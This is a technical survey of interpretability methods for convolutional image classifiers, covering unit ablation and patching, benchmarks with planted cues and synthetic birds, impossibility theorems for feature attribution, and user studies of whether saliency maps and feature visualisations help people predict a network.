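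The class harmed most is hard to predict from what activates the unit. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict this class from a unit's selectivity for every class, using three networks for training and two for testing. It was right for only 38% of the units, though that is far better than random guessing among 365 classes. For the bed unit, most people would probably have guessed "bedroom", but the class harmed most was "youth hostel".

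How much one unit matters also depends on training. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet while randomly switching off half of the units in its last convolutional layer in each training batch. This spread the information across more units, and the largest class loss shrank for every unit in that layer. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that several units can represent the same feature, and that some units matter to most classes, some to a few and some to none.

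### Removing the units a class relies on

Because units can back each other up, an experimenter can remove several together. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, using a VGG-16 trained on the same kinds of places. They set each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer to zero in turn and ranked the units by how much this damaged performance on one class. They used training photographs for the ranking and other photographs to measure the results, so chance features of the test set could not affect the ranking.

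For "ski resort", the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The test was to tell ski resorts from all other places, with chance at 50%:

| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All but the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

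The other classes gave similar results. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. So 20 units are nearly enough to recognise a class in this test, and the network does poorly without them.

This is the best evidence here in favour of studying single units. Bau and colleagues also found that important units are mostly more active when their class is present. But setting a unit to zero has no effect if it is already at zero, so this kind of ablation can only find important units among the active ones. Many other active units may contribute little to that class. Bau and colleagues found the 20 units by measuring their effects, and choosing the 20 most active units might have given a different set.

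In their study of adversarial attacks, they altered a photograph of a ski resort very slightly so that the network labelled it "bedroom". The activations for snow, mountains, houses and trees fell, while those for beds, people's heads and sofas rose. Across 1,000 attacked photographs, the units whose activations changed most were the ones important to the original and new classes. Comparing two nearly identical images with different labels may therefore reveal more about a decision than finding the most active unit in one image.

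### Does a network need selective units?

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that ablation tests a network that has already learned to rely on its units. It can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. They trained new networks with an extra term in the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the units, so a negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. They trained 20 networks for each setting. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. When average selectivity was reduced to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the extra term. Encouraging selectivity always lowered accuracy, to about 25% at the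 strongest setting.

Selectivity might have shifted from single units to mixtures of units, where the extra term could not measure it. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective mixtures and found that selectivity had fallen there too.

These results do not contradict Bau and colleagues, because a network that has learned a snow detector can depend on it even if other networks do well without one. Ablation is the more relevant test for a particular photograph and trained network. But Leavitt and Morcos's experiment is a good reason not to assume that another network's units will be as easy to name.

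In their paper on falsifiable research, Morcos and Leavitt say the claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to test. They replace it with the refutable prediction that removing units selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to the units' selectivity. Under a rival hypothesis, the network relies on mixtures of units, so removing a curve-selective mixture should reduce accuracy more than removing single units.

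The same test could apply to Zeiler and Fergus's grass map. If the network uses the map as evidence of grass, setting it to zero should lower the scores of classes that usually appear on grass, and lower them more in photographs with more grass. A projection does not show how the map affects class scores.

### What should replace the activation?

An experimenter who removes an activation must replace it with some value, just as an occlusion map needs a fill. Zero is a common value in a ReLU network, but it can create an unnatural combination of activations. If the units for eyes, nose and fur are all strongly active and only the unit for dogs' faces is set to zero, the later layers receive activations that perhaps no photograph would produce. Their output may then reflect the unnatural combination as well as the missing information.

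Morcos and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that replacing a unit's activation with its mean did significantly more damage than setting it to zero. They don't establish why, but one possible reason is that the mean can be a value the unit never takes. For example, a unit that has an activation of 10 for one photograph in ten and zero for the rest has a mean of 1.

The measured effect of a unit also depends on whether its activation is replaced with zero or with its mean. Suppose a unit's activation varies little between photographs, with a mean of 9.5 and a value of 10 for this one, and its weight to the class is 3. Replacing the activation with zero lowers the class score by 30, which shows that the network relies on the unit. Replacing it with the mean lowers the score by only 1.5, because the unit contributes almost the same amount to every photograph and so hardly explains why this one got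 its label. The most active unit in a layer could easily be like this.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, also lists random values and resampling. Resampling uses the same unit's response to another input, so the value is realistic for that unit but may not fit the activations around it.

Another option is to weaken the unit's signal instead of removing it. Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues, in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, reduced the outgoing weights of neurons in four ImageNet networks: three convolutional designs from the 2010s and the newer ConvNeXt. They call a neuron critical for a class if this significantly lowers the class's output before the softmax, harmful if it significantly raises it, and neutral otherwise. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times, reducing the weights to between about 1% and 50% of their original size,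 and 98 to 100% of the neurons they identified appeared every time. The results do not depend on switching neurons off completely, which partly answers the objection about unnatural states.

Masking fewer than 20% of a class's critical neurons, starting with the most important, made accuracy on that class collapse. Averaged over ten classes, half of the critical neurons made up at most 3.8% of a network, so all of them make up no more than about 8%. Leavitt and Morcos found that most units in their ResNets were active for at least 80% of images, even in networks trained to be more selective. Although the two studies used different training data and tests, together they suggest that most units active for a photograph are not critical to its class.

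That conclusion is about active units, which may not be the most active ones. Ahmad and colleagues ranked neurons by effect but did not compare these effects with activation size, so their results don't show how often the most active unit is neutral or harmful.

### Copying activations between images

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a chosen second image. For the car, an experimenter could use the original photograph and a copy with the wheel painted out:

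1. Run the original and save its activations.
2. Run the altered copy and record the output.
3. Run the altered copy again, but replace one activation with the saved value.
4. Calculate how much of the lost output returns.

If $m$ is the lead of "car wheel" over its closest rival, the restored share is

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{altered}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{altered}}}$$

If the lead is 6 in the original, −2 in the altered copy and 4 after patching, then patching restores 6 of the 8 points lost, a share of 0.75. Patching the text unit might restore none of the lead, even if that unit is the most active one in both images.

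Patching can also reveal backup units that single ablations miss. Suppose the score is $\max(a,b)$ and both units are equally active in the original image but off in the altered one. Removing just one unit from the original leaves the score unchanged, but restoring just one in the altered image recovers the full score.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns that in patching, the copied value may not fit the rest of the altered run, and that the behaviour may depend on several activations together rather than on one. It recommends using patching alongside ablation and controls that patch unrelated activations.

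Recent studies of vision models mostly patch larger parts of the network than single units. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested nine models that answer questions about images, using pairs such as a blue banana and a yellow one. Copying activations at the text positions changed the answer in 0 to 2% of cases. Copying only those at the image positions kept 97 to 101% of the full effect in most of the named model families, but 70% in Qwen2-VL. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) kept the image the same and changed the prompt, then measured how often patching one component changed the model's top answer. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a method that puts the internal activations for one image patch into a neutral image to estimate the patch's causal contribution. These experiments can locate information that affects an answer, but they do not measure how often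 a strongly active unit is irrelevant.

Han and colleagues' "Despair" feature was active far from what caused it, and *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in a vision transformer trained to count objects. One experiment copied the activation at object A's position from an image of A and a second object into the same position in an image of A alone. When the copied activation came from a middle layer, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. By that layer, the activation at A's position also carried information about the second object, which a picture of A would not have revealed.

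## How do the methods do when the true cause is known?

For an ordinary classifier, nobody has a correct map to compare an explanation with. An experimenter can compute the effect of any single change to a photograph, but there are too many possible changes to try them all, and the results depend on which fill replaces the original pixels. Judging a map by eye only tests whether it looks plausible. *AttributionLab* (2023) notes that if the network uses the object but the map highlights something else, nobody can tell that the map is at fault. Researchers have therefore built networks and datasets for which they know at least part of the answer in advance.

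### Inputs that cannot matter

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) starts from a test called the Grid Pointing Game. An experimenter puts four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid, makes a map for one of the classes, and calculates the share of the map's positive values that falls in that class's cell. The best possible score is 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25. But a convolutional network processes the whole grid and pools the results, so a dog in one corner can raise the network's output for another breed in the opposite corner. A map that highlights both dogs may therefore be faithful and still score below 1.

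Rao and colleagues removed this doubt with a test called DiFull, in which each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so no pixel in the other three cells can affect its score. They also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners. A method that highlights anything typical of the class will then pick out both, although only one can have affected the score being explained. They made 2,000 maps with each method, using VGG11 and ResNet18.

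Occlusion did well with a 16-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time. This was almost guaranteed, because covering a photograph that has no connection to the score doesn't change the score. Occlusion can assign a value to the wrong cell only when the square straddles the border between two cells.

RISE did poorly even here, because a pixel in a disconnected cell gets credit whenever it shares a random mask with pixels that matter. Rao and colleagues used only 1,000 masks, far fewer than Petsiuk and colleagues, but using more would not reduce the values for irrelevant pixels to zero. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class because it pools gradients over the whole grid.

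Guided backpropagation was nearly perfect, as were the plain gradient and the other backward methods. These methods send a signal back along the network's connections, none of which lead to the other cells. The deconvnet does the same, so it should also pass, though Rao and colleagues did not test it. Passing is therefore very weak evidence that a backward method's maps are faithful. Even a network with random weights would keep its guided backpropagation maps inside the right cell, but they would be useless as explanations of what it had learned. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull cannot assess a map within the target cell, and most of the doubts about projections concern that part of the map.

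### A cue that the network must use

If every training photograph of one class has a watermark, a network may learn to use the watermark, but it may do just as well by using the object. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, ruled out the second possibility by making the object useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two bird species, kept each label with probability $r$ and switched it otherwise. With $r = 0.5$ the labels are random, so a network that uses only the birds has an expected accuracy of 50% on new photographs. They then added a cue to every photograph whose new label was positive. A network that reaches 95% accuracy must be using the cue.

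The cue was a watermark, a blur, some noise, or a change in brightness or hue, always within a known region. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks of the ResNet-34 design, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For each of these they measured how much of the map fell on the cue's region $F$, where $s_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$:

$$\text{share}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

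A faithful map should have a share close to 1. The region also counts in photographs without the cue, because the network can use the cue's absence as evidence for the negative class.

Zhou and colleagues tested the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP (which approximates Shapley values). They did not test occlusion, the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. None of the five came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A uniform map would have scored 40%.

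LIME and SHAP also hide parts of the image, so occlusion probably shares some of their failures. The maps often found a watermark more easily when it was present than when it was absent, and Zhou and colleagues point out that hiding a watermark is easier than constructing one. Suppose a class score is 8 with a watermark in one corner and −8 without it. Covering the watermark with a grey square lowers the score by 16, so the occlusion map marks it clearly. In a photograph without the watermark, the score stays at −8 wherever the square is placed, so the map is blank even though the network relies on the same corner. Occlusion could also miss a large blurred region, because the network may still detect the blur from the part left visible.

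Only SHAP with the watermark produced maps that improved consistently as the cue became more visible, so those maps were most helpful when the cue was already easy to see and the user needed less help. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method before relying on it, by training a network that is guaranteed to use a known feature and checking that the method finds it.

Yona and Greenfeld's two-object tasks follow a similar principle. Guided backpropagation passed them, but the evidence is example maps without a score.

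An earlier benchmark requires knowing only a feature's relative importance. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compared pairs of networks and pairs of inputs for which this was known, and found that some methods are more likely than others to highlight features that don't matter.

### Birds with removable parts

A watermark test, which has one right answer, doesn't capture how the several parts of a real object may matter to different degrees. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) made a dataset of computer-drawn birds in 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To test the importance of the beak, they redraw the scene without it and measure the change in the class score.

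Removing a part leaves no grey square in the image. Hesse and colleagues also removed random parts from half of the training images and accepted as correct every species that matched the remaining parts, so the networks had learned how to respond to a bird without a beak. Together, these choices address most of the objections to covering part of an image with an ordinary fill.

They tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The methods again did not include occlusion, the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. In the table, "order" measures how well a map ranks the five parts by their effect on the score. "Class" measures how often a map for one species gives more weight to that species' parts than a map for another species does. For both measures, chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1.

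| Network | RISE: order, class | Grad-CAM: order, class | Integrated gradients: order, class |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.73, 0.83 | 0.75, 0.93 | 0.67, 0.92 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56, 0.61 | 0.55, 0.78 | 0.59, 0.98 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.79, 0.75 | 0.70, 0.48 | 0.65, 0.91 |

RISE, a relative of occlusion, achieved the best order score of all 24 combinations, 0.79, on the vision transformer, but was barely better than chance on ResNet-50. Even that best score corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.58. Hesse and colleagues conclude that existing methods tend to find the important areas but do not reliably show how important each one is. They add that a map with one value per region may be too simple to describe the network.

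The correct order in this test comes from removing one part at a time, which is occlusion with an ideal patch shape and an ideal fill, so a map made that way would score 1 by definition. An ordinary grey square would score lower because it covers bits of neighbouring parts and looks unfamiliar, so running it on FunnyBirds would measure how much those two defects lower the score. But the test would not lower occlusion's score for missing redundant cues, because the correct order misses them too. Only 50 of 2,592 possible combinations of parts are in use, so a network can often recognise a species from several different sets of parts, and removing any one part may change little. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their order assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately. They partly compensate with other scores, for example by keeping only the parts that a map marks as important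 and checking whether the prediction stays the same.

### Faults the maps revealed and faults they missed

People often use these maps to look for faults in a network. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately introduced faults and examined 15 methods, including the deconvnet and guided backpropagation but not occlusion.

To create one fault, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images that placed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on backgrounds without animals, so it had learned to use them. They then compared each map with a mask that gave all the weight to the background. On the similarity index SSIM, the deconvnet scored 0.60, guided backpropagation 0.58 and the gradient 0.62. With a more lenient mask, the scores were 0.83, 0.82 and 0.83. They concluded that the methods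 can reveal this fault.

That conclusion is too favorable to the deconvnet. The lenient mask is the original mask weighted by the method's own map of the background without the animal. A program that only detects edges would find nearly the same edges in the bamboo with or without a dog in front of it, so it might also score well. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that deconvnet projections from class scores cover the photograph almost uniformly, so a projection would probably include the background even if the network did not use it. A better test would compare these maps with maps of the same photographs from a network that relies on the animals.

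Zhou and colleagues also dispute what the correct answer is. They trained a network on the same data and found that it could reach high accuracy from the animals alone, the backgrounds alone, and both together, so a map that highlights the dog as well as the bamboo might be right.

The methods did worse on other faults. When Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the maps for a mislabelled image closely resembled those from a network trained with the right label, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. A network may well rely on the same dog whichever label it has learned, so these maps may be faithful, but they don't help anyone find the wrong label. When the researchers replaced the weights of the higher layers with random ones, the maps from the deconvnet and guided backpropagation barely changed, as in the earlier randomisation tests.

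They also gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on clothing, handwritten digits, animals or ImageNet. The guided backpropagation maps from the other three networks had a similarity of 0.80 to 0.82 with the clothing network's maps, so a viewer could easily miss that a network had never learned about clothes. The deconvnet's maps differed more, with similarities of 0.36 to 0.63.

In the accompanying user study, 54 people played the part of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. The maps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. These are the median ratings:

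| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People rejected the network trained with wrong labels mainly because its predictions were wrong. For the network that relied on the background, most participants noticed that the map did not highlight the part they expected, but some still recommended the network. With integrated gradients, the median recommendation was the same as for the network with no fault. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely less on the predictions when they know less about the task than they do about dog breeds.

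A false cue is harder to detect when the user does not already suspect it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks that verifiably relied on a planted cue, then tested heatmaps and two other types of explanation. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. The heatmaps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a cue when it did not.

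*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may detect unknown cues. Like the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations of networks that use a false cue with explanations of networks that don't. A researcher who has both sets of maps may find the difference between them useful, but a hospital with a single X-ray classifier has no clean network for comparison. If its staff suspect a marker in the corner, they can cover it and measure the change in the output without making a full map.

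### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Every test so far concerns particular networks, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's value depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

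The theorem concerns questions such as "would the output rise if this feature increased slightly?" If the networks can represent a rich enough set of functions, someone answering only from the values of a complete and linear method cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing. The proof constructs pairs of networks that behave differently near the image, but the method gives the feature the same value in both.

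For example, suppose a function has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1. One such function outputs the feature's value unchanged. Another rises from 0 to 1.5 as the feature increases to 0.75, then falls steadily, passing through 1 when the feature is 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases, since both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the current value. But increasing the feature to 1.1 raises the first output to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.8.

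Occlusion is linear but not complete, because its values for redundant or jointly needed cues do not add up to the change in the output. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover it. This exemption is rather technical, because in the one-feature example, occlusion with a fill of 0 also gives both functions a value of 1 and so can't distinguish them. A reader can't infer from an occlusion map what a smaller change would do.

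The deconvnet isn't complete either, so the theorem is not evidence against it. In the earlier two-pixel network, its values for unit A were 8 and −8, which add up to 0, although the activation was 4 for the image and 0 for a black one.

This theorem, like the one on feature visualisation, is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on almost all of them. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were also close to random guessing on the three image datasets. The features in those three were single pixels, which may explain part of the failure, and the results may not hold for larger patches.

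They propose stating the question precisely and running the network on enough altered inputs to answer it. By their formula, if there is a limit on how fast the output can change, five random tries can be enough to detect a small effect from a single feature 92% of the time. For ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate that about 20,000 runs are needed. Occlusion is a limited version of this approach, with one altered input for each patch, and repeating it with several fills brings it closer to the full version.

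*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once ("complete" here describes a ranking, not a sum). This is because equally good models can rely on different features. If two patches of fur carry the same information, one training run may produce a network that uses the left patch and another a network that uses the right, and no single ranking is faithful to both. This is a problem for claims about what classifiers of a certain kind rely on, but it does not prevent a map from being faithful to one network.

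### Which method has passed which test

Failing a test with planted cues is stronger evidence about a method than passing one, because planted cues are often simpler than natural ones. A watermark sits in one place and predicts the label perfectly, whereas a network trained on ordinary photographs may combine dozens of weak and partly redundant cues. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from current debugging tests might not transfer to real situations. Hesse and colleagues accept that their bird images do not represent natural images, but argue that a method should at least explain a network trained on them.

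Results may not transfer between networks either. RISE did better overall than a simple gradient method on two of the FunnyBirds networks and slightly worse on the third. Guo and colleagues (2025) and Jia and colleagues (2026) included newer networks in their comparisons, but they scored maps by removing pixels and used ordinary classifiers, for which the true cause is unknown.

| Test | Occlusion | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
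|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected inputs (DiFull) | Passed | Not tested, should pass | Passed |
| Planted cue with random labels | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Two objects, one of which sets the label | Not tested | Not tested | Passed, judged by example maps |
| FunnyBirds | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| False cue in the background | Not tested | Unclear | Unclear |
| Wrong labels in training | Not tested | Fault not revealed | Fault not revealed |

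Occlusion clearly passes only one test, which its design almost guarantees it will pass, and the deconvnet passes none convincingly. The most useful missing experiment would be to run both methods on Zhou and colleagues' watermark networks. Occlusion should find a small watermark when it is present but not register its absence. A projection from the class score would probably show the watermark and the bird equally sharply, even though the labels don't depend on the bird.

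## Do the pictures help people predict the network?

Someone who knows what drives a unit should be able to predict how its activation will change when part of a photograph is covered. If a picture shows people what drives the unit, they should predict better with it than without it. Running the network shows whether each prediction was right, so an experimenter needs neither a planted cue nor a map already agreed to be correct. The result also depends on whether people read the picture correctly, since a faithful picture that they misread will not improve their predictions.

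### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

Zeiler and Fergus checked their projections by covering part of a photograph. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people to predict the results of such a check. They made two copies of photographs that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1, and covered part of each copy with a 90-pixel square filled with the average colour of the pixels beneath. In one copy the square was at the position that lowered the activation most, and in the other at the position that left it highest. These positions are the two extremes of an occlusion map for that unit. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

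One group did this without help. The other four saw nine reference images for the unit:

- feature visualisations, synthesised with a popular method by Chris Olah and colleagues;
- top-activating photographs;
- a mixture of five photographs and four synthesised images;
- top-activating photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch.

The experiment involved 323 people recruited online, and the main analysis used 50 per condition. Each person made one choice for each of 18 units from nine layers. Participants who saw reference images first had to get every trial in a practice block right, and hidden checks excluded careless participants.

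Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was 60±3% without pictures and 68±4% with synthesised images (67% in the paper's main text). The other three kinds of picture gave 66 to 67%. Only the group without pictures differed significantly from the rest.

This gain is small. If people know the answer in a share $k$ of trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is $k + (1-k)/2$. An accuracy of 60% therefore corresponds to knowing the answer in 20% of trials, and 68% to knowing it in 36%. On this simple model, people with the synthesised images were still guessing in almost two thirds of trials.

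Rules that ignore the unit did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered scored 63%, and so did always choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform area. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores, because the two lead authors took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd. They had designed the task and saw the same images several times, so ordinary users would probably not do better.

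People's accuracy varied widely between units. They did very well on a few, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but worse than chance on another. They tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects. The squares covered about 16% of the image, which is too large to test whether people can tell a unit that responds to eyes from one that responds to whole faces.

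The result for the blurred photographs is the most relevant to deconvnets because each photograph, like a projection, showed what was in the important region and hid most of the rest. Zimmermann and colleagues found that region by testing which patch gave the highest activation when left sharp. The blurred photographs were still no more helpful than whole ones.

### Recognising the right photograph is easier

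People had done much better on an earlier task. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants two photographs, one from the top of a unit's activation range and one from the bottom, and asked which activated the unit more. In the first experiment, ten people were right 92±2% of the time with photographs as reference images and 82±4% with synthesised images, but close to chance without reference images. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthesised images. In a second experiment with 23 people, photographs again helped more, and there was no significant difference between experts and laypeople.

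The pictures raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points when people chose between two photographs, but by only 6 to 8 points when they predicted the effect of covering part of a photograph with a square. This is probably because people can choose the right photograph without knowing which part of it the feature responds to. For example, someone who mistakes the branch feature in Ferrando and colleagues' study for a bird detector will still choose a photograph of a bird on a branch over one of a car. But the same person will wrongly predict that covering the bird affects the feature more than covering the branch.

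Borowski and colleagues also varied how many images people saw. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthesised images. With nine images from each end of the activation range, it rose to 91% for photographs and 72% for synthesised images. Three participants said that the images from the bottom of the range, which Zeiler and Fergus's grids leave out, were important to their decisions.

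People's accuracy also depends on how extreme the test photographs are. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with two networks, a ResNet-50 and a version trained on far more images, but used less extreme test photographs. At the 99th percentile, where a photograph activates the unit more strongly than 99% of others do, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as reference images and nearly to chance with synthesised ones. It fell further at the 95th percentile. This is direct evidence that people learn little from top images about a unit's more moderate activations.

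Zimmermann and colleagues designed their 2023 study mainly to find out whether larger networks are easier to understand. They might be, because with more units there is less need for one unit to respond to several things. The study had more than 1,900 participants and compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, with training sets from 1 million to 400 million images. With photographs as reference images, participants' accuracy was around 80% for every network, and slightly lower for the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than for GoogLeNet. The researchers tested single units, so the result might be different for directions that combine many units.

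### More natural synthesised images

Some of the difficulty may come from how strange synthesised images look. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) proposed MACO, which keeps the amplitudes of an image's waves at their average for natural photographs and adjusts only the phases. They tested it on VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer with a version of the two-squares task. After excluding 17 of 191 recruits who did significantly worse than chance, they compared four conditions: MACO with a mask that fades unimportant areas, MACO without the mask, Olah's method, and no pictures.

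Both versions of MACO helped people significantly more than Olah's method, which did not differ significantly from showing no pictures. Fel and colleagues report the differences in log-odds. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without pictures would be right about 79% of the time with plain MACO, 75% with masked MACO and 66% with Olah's method. The 66% figure is close to what Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2021, so the two studies may agree on the size of the effect, although only one found it significant.

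This is the best result for any synthesised image in these experiments, but it comes from an easier kind of unit, class outputs such as "broccoli" and "hot dog". A participant who recognised broccoli in the reference images only had to choose the copy where it was still visible. The word "broccoli" might have helped as much, but this was not tested because no group received the class names. The feature maps that Zeiler and Fergus projected have no such names.

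The placement of the squares also affects scores. In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the squares as in the 2021 study, and participants who saw no pictures were right 83% of the time because one square often covered only background. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the pictures help unless it is compared with the score of a group that saw none. For the main experiment, they moved that square to another object or another part of the same object.

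### Learning what a classifier relies on

An occlusion map of the test photograph would make the two-squares task trivial, since it records the answer. A more useful test is whether maps for some photographs help people predict the network's output for others. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran this test with 1,150 participants and six kinds of map, including occlusion:

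1. Show a participant five photographs with the network's answers and, except in the baseline group, a map for each.
2. Show seven new photographs without maps, and ask what the network will answer.
3. Repeat both steps until there have been three rounds.

Removing the maps in step 2 is important because a map that simply encoded the predicted class would otherwise let people score perfectly without teaching them anything about how the network chose that class.

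| Task | Accuracy without maps | Accuracy after occlusion maps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 56, 66, 63% | 71, 76, 78% | 1.22 |
| Two families of leaves | 70, 77, 79% | 79, 86, 83% | 1.10 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59, 62, 59% | 51, 60, 55% | 0.92 |

The three percentages are for the three rounds. For occlusion, only the improvement on huskies and wolves was statistically significant. That network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and half the examples were ones it got wrong, so being able to tell a husky from a wolf helped little. Another group saw maps of what is eye-catching in a photograph, computed without the network, and did slightly worse than the group with no maps. So the benefit came from what the occlusion maps showed, not just from having something extra to look at.

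This is good evidence that occlusion maps can teach people something true about a classifier. Grad-CAM did better still on this task, with a ratio of 1.34. But none of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which part of an image the network uses, but not which feature of that part. When a map highlights the snow behind a wolf, people can tell what the network is using. When it highlights a fox's ear, the network could be using the ear's shape, colour or edge. Colin and colleagues also found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports their explanation. There were only three tasks, though, so other differences between them could have produced this pattern.

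They also found that faithfulness scores did not predict which maps helped people, and that maps with higher scores may even have helped less. They measured faithfulness with the deletion test, which can give a map a higher score because it was made with the same fill the test uses. The weak relationship may therefore be due as much to flaws in the score as to any gap between faithfulness and usefulness.

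### Persuading and informing

A picture can make people more likely to accept a network's predictions without helping them tell which ones are correct. Suppose a test has equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and that without pictures someone accepts 60% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. If pictures raise these figures to 80% and 60%, the person accepts more predictions but is no better at telling correct from wrong, because the gap is still 20 points. If the figures become 70% and 30%, the pictures have helped, because the gap has grown to 40 points even though the person accepts the same number of predictions overall.

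Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured both figures in *HIVE*. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants, on Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be interpretable. One of these networks, BagNet, makes a heatmap of the evidence for each class and predicts the class whose heatmap has the largest sum. Participants saw a photograph and an explanation, but no class names, and judged whether the prediction was correct.

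| Explanation and photographs | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions in every row. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The small gaps are good evidence that the maps did not help people much in spotting errors. They are weaker evidence that the maps led anyone to accept a prediction, because no group judged the predictions without explanations, and some participants may have assumed that a computer is usually right.

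Other answers suggest that people value explanations more than their results justify. For low-risk uses, participants would prefer a network without explanations to one with them only if it was, on average, 6.2% more accurate. For high-risk uses, the figure was 10.9%. After learning their scores, they lowered their ratings of how well they understood the method from 3.8 to 3.5, where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". Several said they had expected to do better. In the earlier debugging study, some people also recommended selling a network even though its maps highlighted the background.

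A map can be faithful even if it doesn't help people spot the network's errors, because a faithful map explains the network's answer whether or not that answer is right. Kim and colleagues therefore also showed people four maps for different classes and asked which class was correct and which the network had chosen. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the network was wrong about a bird, Grad-CAM maps gave people some help in identifying the network's choice (53.6% right) but almost none in identifying the correct class (26.4%).

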